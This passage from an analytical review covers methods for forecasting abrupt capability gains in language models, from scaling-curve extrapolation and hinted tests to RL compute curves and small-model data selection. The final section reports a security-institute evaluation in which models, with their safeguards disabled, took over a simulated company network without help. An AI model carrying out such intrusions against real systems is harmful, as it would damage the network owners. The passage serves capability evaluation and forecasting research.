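A flat average can hide changes on individual questions. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the questions in several multiple-choice tests by how well models below the scale where accuracy jumps had done on them. On the hardest questions, performance fell with scale before it rose. On the easiest, it rose, fell, and then rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled until performance on the easiest questions began its second rise, at about the scale where overall accuracy started to climb sharply.

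One hard question asks which way heat "doesn't flow". Small models assigned an average probability of 29% to an answer that would be right without the "doesn't", and 18% to the correct one. A somewhat larger model may do worse on such a question because it handles everything except the negation.

To forecast a jump in accuracy, Wu and Lo fit separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, using only models below the threshold. They extrapolate both curves, average them and convert the result into accuracy. Across 56 models, this method predicted the rise on MMLU, while an ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy did not. The graphs extend to about 10²⁴ training operations, so if the small models are those below about 3 × 10²², as in the heat example, the extrapolation covers roughly a thirtyfold range.

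Wu and Lo plot these forecasts but don't report a typical error. They located each threshold by eye on the complete graph, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Their curve for easy questions is also a fifth-degree polynomial, whose highest term grows 32-fold when its input doubles, so a small change in the fit could greatly change the forecast.

### Giving small models part of the answer

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test itself easier. They show the model the beginning of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third version, a stronger "teacher" model influences the choice of each token. A hint level H controls the amount of help, and H = 0 is the original test.

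Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, even for models that scored almost zero without help. They fitted one formula to all the models and hint levels:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. L and A are the bottom and top of the curve, and F is a floor for models that can't do the task. Because the formula adds compute and hints together, they can substitute for each other at a fixed rate. If β₁ is 1.5 and β₂ is 4.5, raising H by 1 has the same effect as raising C by 3, so a model with a full hint would score as well as an unaided model with 1,000 times its compute.

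The main test used Delphi, a series of models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. The formula used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the largest model's GSM8K score to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and including models with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several model families and tests, hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

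This is the most impressive extrapolation of the group, covering a factor of 1,000 in compute, but it depended on training models of the same size more than once. Delphi has three seeds at every size except the largest. When only the original seed at each size was used, the teacher method's average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. That is consistent with the need to average over runs, which the random-draw view implies, but it isn't evidence that runs fall into two clusters. The largest model was trained only once, so nobody knows how much its score would change with another seed.

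The main results also leave out families in which every model scored zero, so they give little evidence of how often the method would predict a skill that never arrives. At the frontier, the teacher method has another problem because there may be no stronger model to act as the teacher. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried replacing the stronger model with one from the same family that had been given the solutions, but the forecasts were poor.

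### Watching the run itself

Another option is to start training and forecast the rest of the run. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small neural network trained to do this on 144 published training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets. The network predicts a model's later test scores from its scores so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It doesn't assume that scores follow any particular curve.

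After the first 20% of a run, the network's forecasts for the remaining 80% were off by an average of 1.99 points across 66 tests. The standard method, which converts loss into a score with an S-shaped curve, was off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. About 90% of the improvement came from using the history of test scores, and the rest came from using token probabilities. The network also gave a range meant to contain 80% of the true scores, and the range contained 77.6% of them.

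Predicting which of two runs would finish with the better score was harder. The network was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the standard method. Scores on some tests also remained difficult to predict. On BoolQ, the network's predictions were off by 5.3 points on average, compared with 7.0 for guessing the average score from the training runs.

This approach suits the random-draw view because it uses data from the run being predicted. But it can extrapolate by a factor of five at most, so the developer must first complete at least a fifth of the run. Sudden failures may not be detectable that early. For the two unstable Pythia runs described earlier, van der Wal and colleagues could not reliably predict final scores until more than 80% of training was complete.

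### Curves for reinforcement learning

Developers also need to forecast what a model will gain from reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed the formula

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that solve a problem, R₀ is its starting value, and A is its ceiling. C is the compute spent so far, M is the compute at which R has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, M is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1, the model reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000.

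Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. The runs were long, but the predictions extended them by only two to three times, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

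The curve describes a particular training recipe, and small technical choices can change its ceiling. Using 32-bit numbers in the last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some of the setups Khatri and colleagues tried became unstable after about 4,000 hours, which a smooth curve fitted to the earlier part of training would not have predicted.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the ceiling is hard to estimate unless the run is long enough to approach it. For shorter runs, the paper uses a simpler local approximation. It also reports that pretraining loss strongly predicts the score after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and does so better than it predicts the score before reinforcement learning begins. This makes forecasting from loss more promising, but models pretrained on different data can still respond very differently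 to reinforcement learning.

Forecasts for one subject may not hold for another. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of fitted curves varied with the training mixture and the subject tested. The same mathematics training changed the performance of a Qwen model and a Gemma model in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

The measured effect of training also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Training often made the models more likely to solve a mathematics problem on the first try but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 tries. On a planning task called BoxNet, though, the Qwen model improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one try and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. A forecast of a model's typical attempt can therefore be wrong about what a persistent user could get out of it, which may matter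 more for a dangerous skill.

### Choosing data with small models

Sometimes a developer only needs to predict which of two data recipes will give the better model, not its score. Developers commonly train a small proxy model on each recipe and choose the recipe whose proxy does better. To find out how often this works, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained the collection of models that Chang and colleagues later used in their safety study. The collection has 1,050 models, covering the 25 data recipes at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. The team stopped the second and third seeds early at every size except the largest.

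The 25 recipes form 300 pairs. For each pair, the winner at a small size was compared with the winner at 1 billion parameters, using average scores on ten multiple-choice tests. Training a model with 150 million parameters took only about 2% of the compute of the full-size model. Predictions based on models of this size were right for about 80% of the pairs and wrong for about 60 of the 300.

Some of those mistakes are probably unavoidable. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points for some recipes. If two recipes truly differ by 1 point and both have a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing one full-size run of each picks the wrong recipe about 36% of the time. DataDecide treats averages over three seeds as the correct answer, but for such a pair those averages would still pick the wrong recipe about 27% of the time.

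Some recipes also overtake others as models grow, which a ranking at a single size can't predict. A scaling law fitted at several sizes could in principle predict this, but the eight versions that Magnusson and colleagues tried did no better than single-size rankings for the same compute.

Success depended heavily on the test. Tiny models could rank recipes for ARC Easy, but even models close to full size were little help for BoolQ. Small models could not write working programs, so their scores on two programming tests were useless for choosing data. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that the small models gave to the correct program, they picked the right recipe about 80% of the time. This supports the scoring view, but the same change did not help on two mathematics tests. On multiple-choice tests, it helped mostly at small sizes. Closer to full size, scores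 that accounted for the wrong options worked better.

Hyperparameters can also change which dataset gives better results. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 125-million-parameter models on a web collection and on a version with more of the duplicate text removed. The original collection gave better results at one learning rate, but the version with fewer duplicates did at a slightly higher one.

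They explain this with a single training step. For a learning rate η, the loss changes by roughly −aη + bη², where a measures how well the training text points the model in the right direction and b measures the harm from overshooting. Suppose a is 3 and b is 10 for one dataset, and both are 2 for another. At a learning rate of 0.05, the first dataset lowers the loss more (by 0.125, compared with 0.095), but at 0.2 the second lowers it more (by 0.32, compared with 0.20).

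With a very low learning rate, the overshoot term nearly disappears. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the proxy models at a rate at least 30 times lower than usual. The resulting models are poor, but their ranking of 23 data recipes correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from 1-billion-parameter models tuned separately for each recipe. This is strong evidence for the tuning view with respect to loss.

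A data mixture chosen with small proxy models may not carry over to much larger ones, because the best mixture can change with model size. *InfoLaw* (2026) finds that small models do best with a high share of top-quality text, while larger ones benefit more from variety. According to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), very small proxies become inaccurate when developers want to improve harder skills, such as mathematics and coding, together. A proxy could also show no benefit from a source that the full-size model would learn from, because the source's share of the data is below the critical mixing ratio for a model that small.

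### A steady index and a sudden success

The best models' combined benchmark scores have followed a fairly steady trend. The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, above the trend and 5 points ahead of the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate, a 5-point gain would take a little over four months.

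The trend was a useful guide, but its predictions were noticeably off. It tracks progress over time, which mixes larger models with better data and training methods, so it can't isolate the effect of scale. The index can also change steadily while the skills it combines change suddenly, for the same reason that the quantization model predicts a smooth loss.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that, in a cybersecurity test, both models took over a simulated company network in every run they completed, whereas an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

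The result can't show that scale was responsible for the difference between the models, because OpenAI has not published how they differ in size, data and post-training. This holds even if one model lacked the skill and the next one had it, as a supporter of the threshold view would say.

The sudden change may instead be a result of the scoring, because the test counts only a complete takeover. As in the 100-step programming example, a small gain in reliability at each step could turn frequent failure into frequent success, although real attackers can retry a failed step. Comparing how far each model got in its failed runs would be a better test. If Sol regularly reached the last few steps before failing, the change was much less sudden than it looks.

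The institute's repeated runs of the same finished model do little to test the random-draw view, because they measure how reliable GPT-6 Astra is rather than how often OpenAI's recipe would produce a model with this skill. GPT-6.2 Astra's success would count as a second draw only if that model came from a separate pretraining run. There is even less evidence for or against the tuning view, since better settings could have made the difference but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

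The methods in this section probably would not have given much warning. Fine-tuning requires examples of the task, and hints require a solution. van Adrichem and colleagues suggest extending hints to long tasks by letting a weaker model take over partway through a successful attempt. But the institute had not planted a way into this network, and the models did original security research to find one. There may have been no successful attempt to use for hints until GPT-6 Astra made one.
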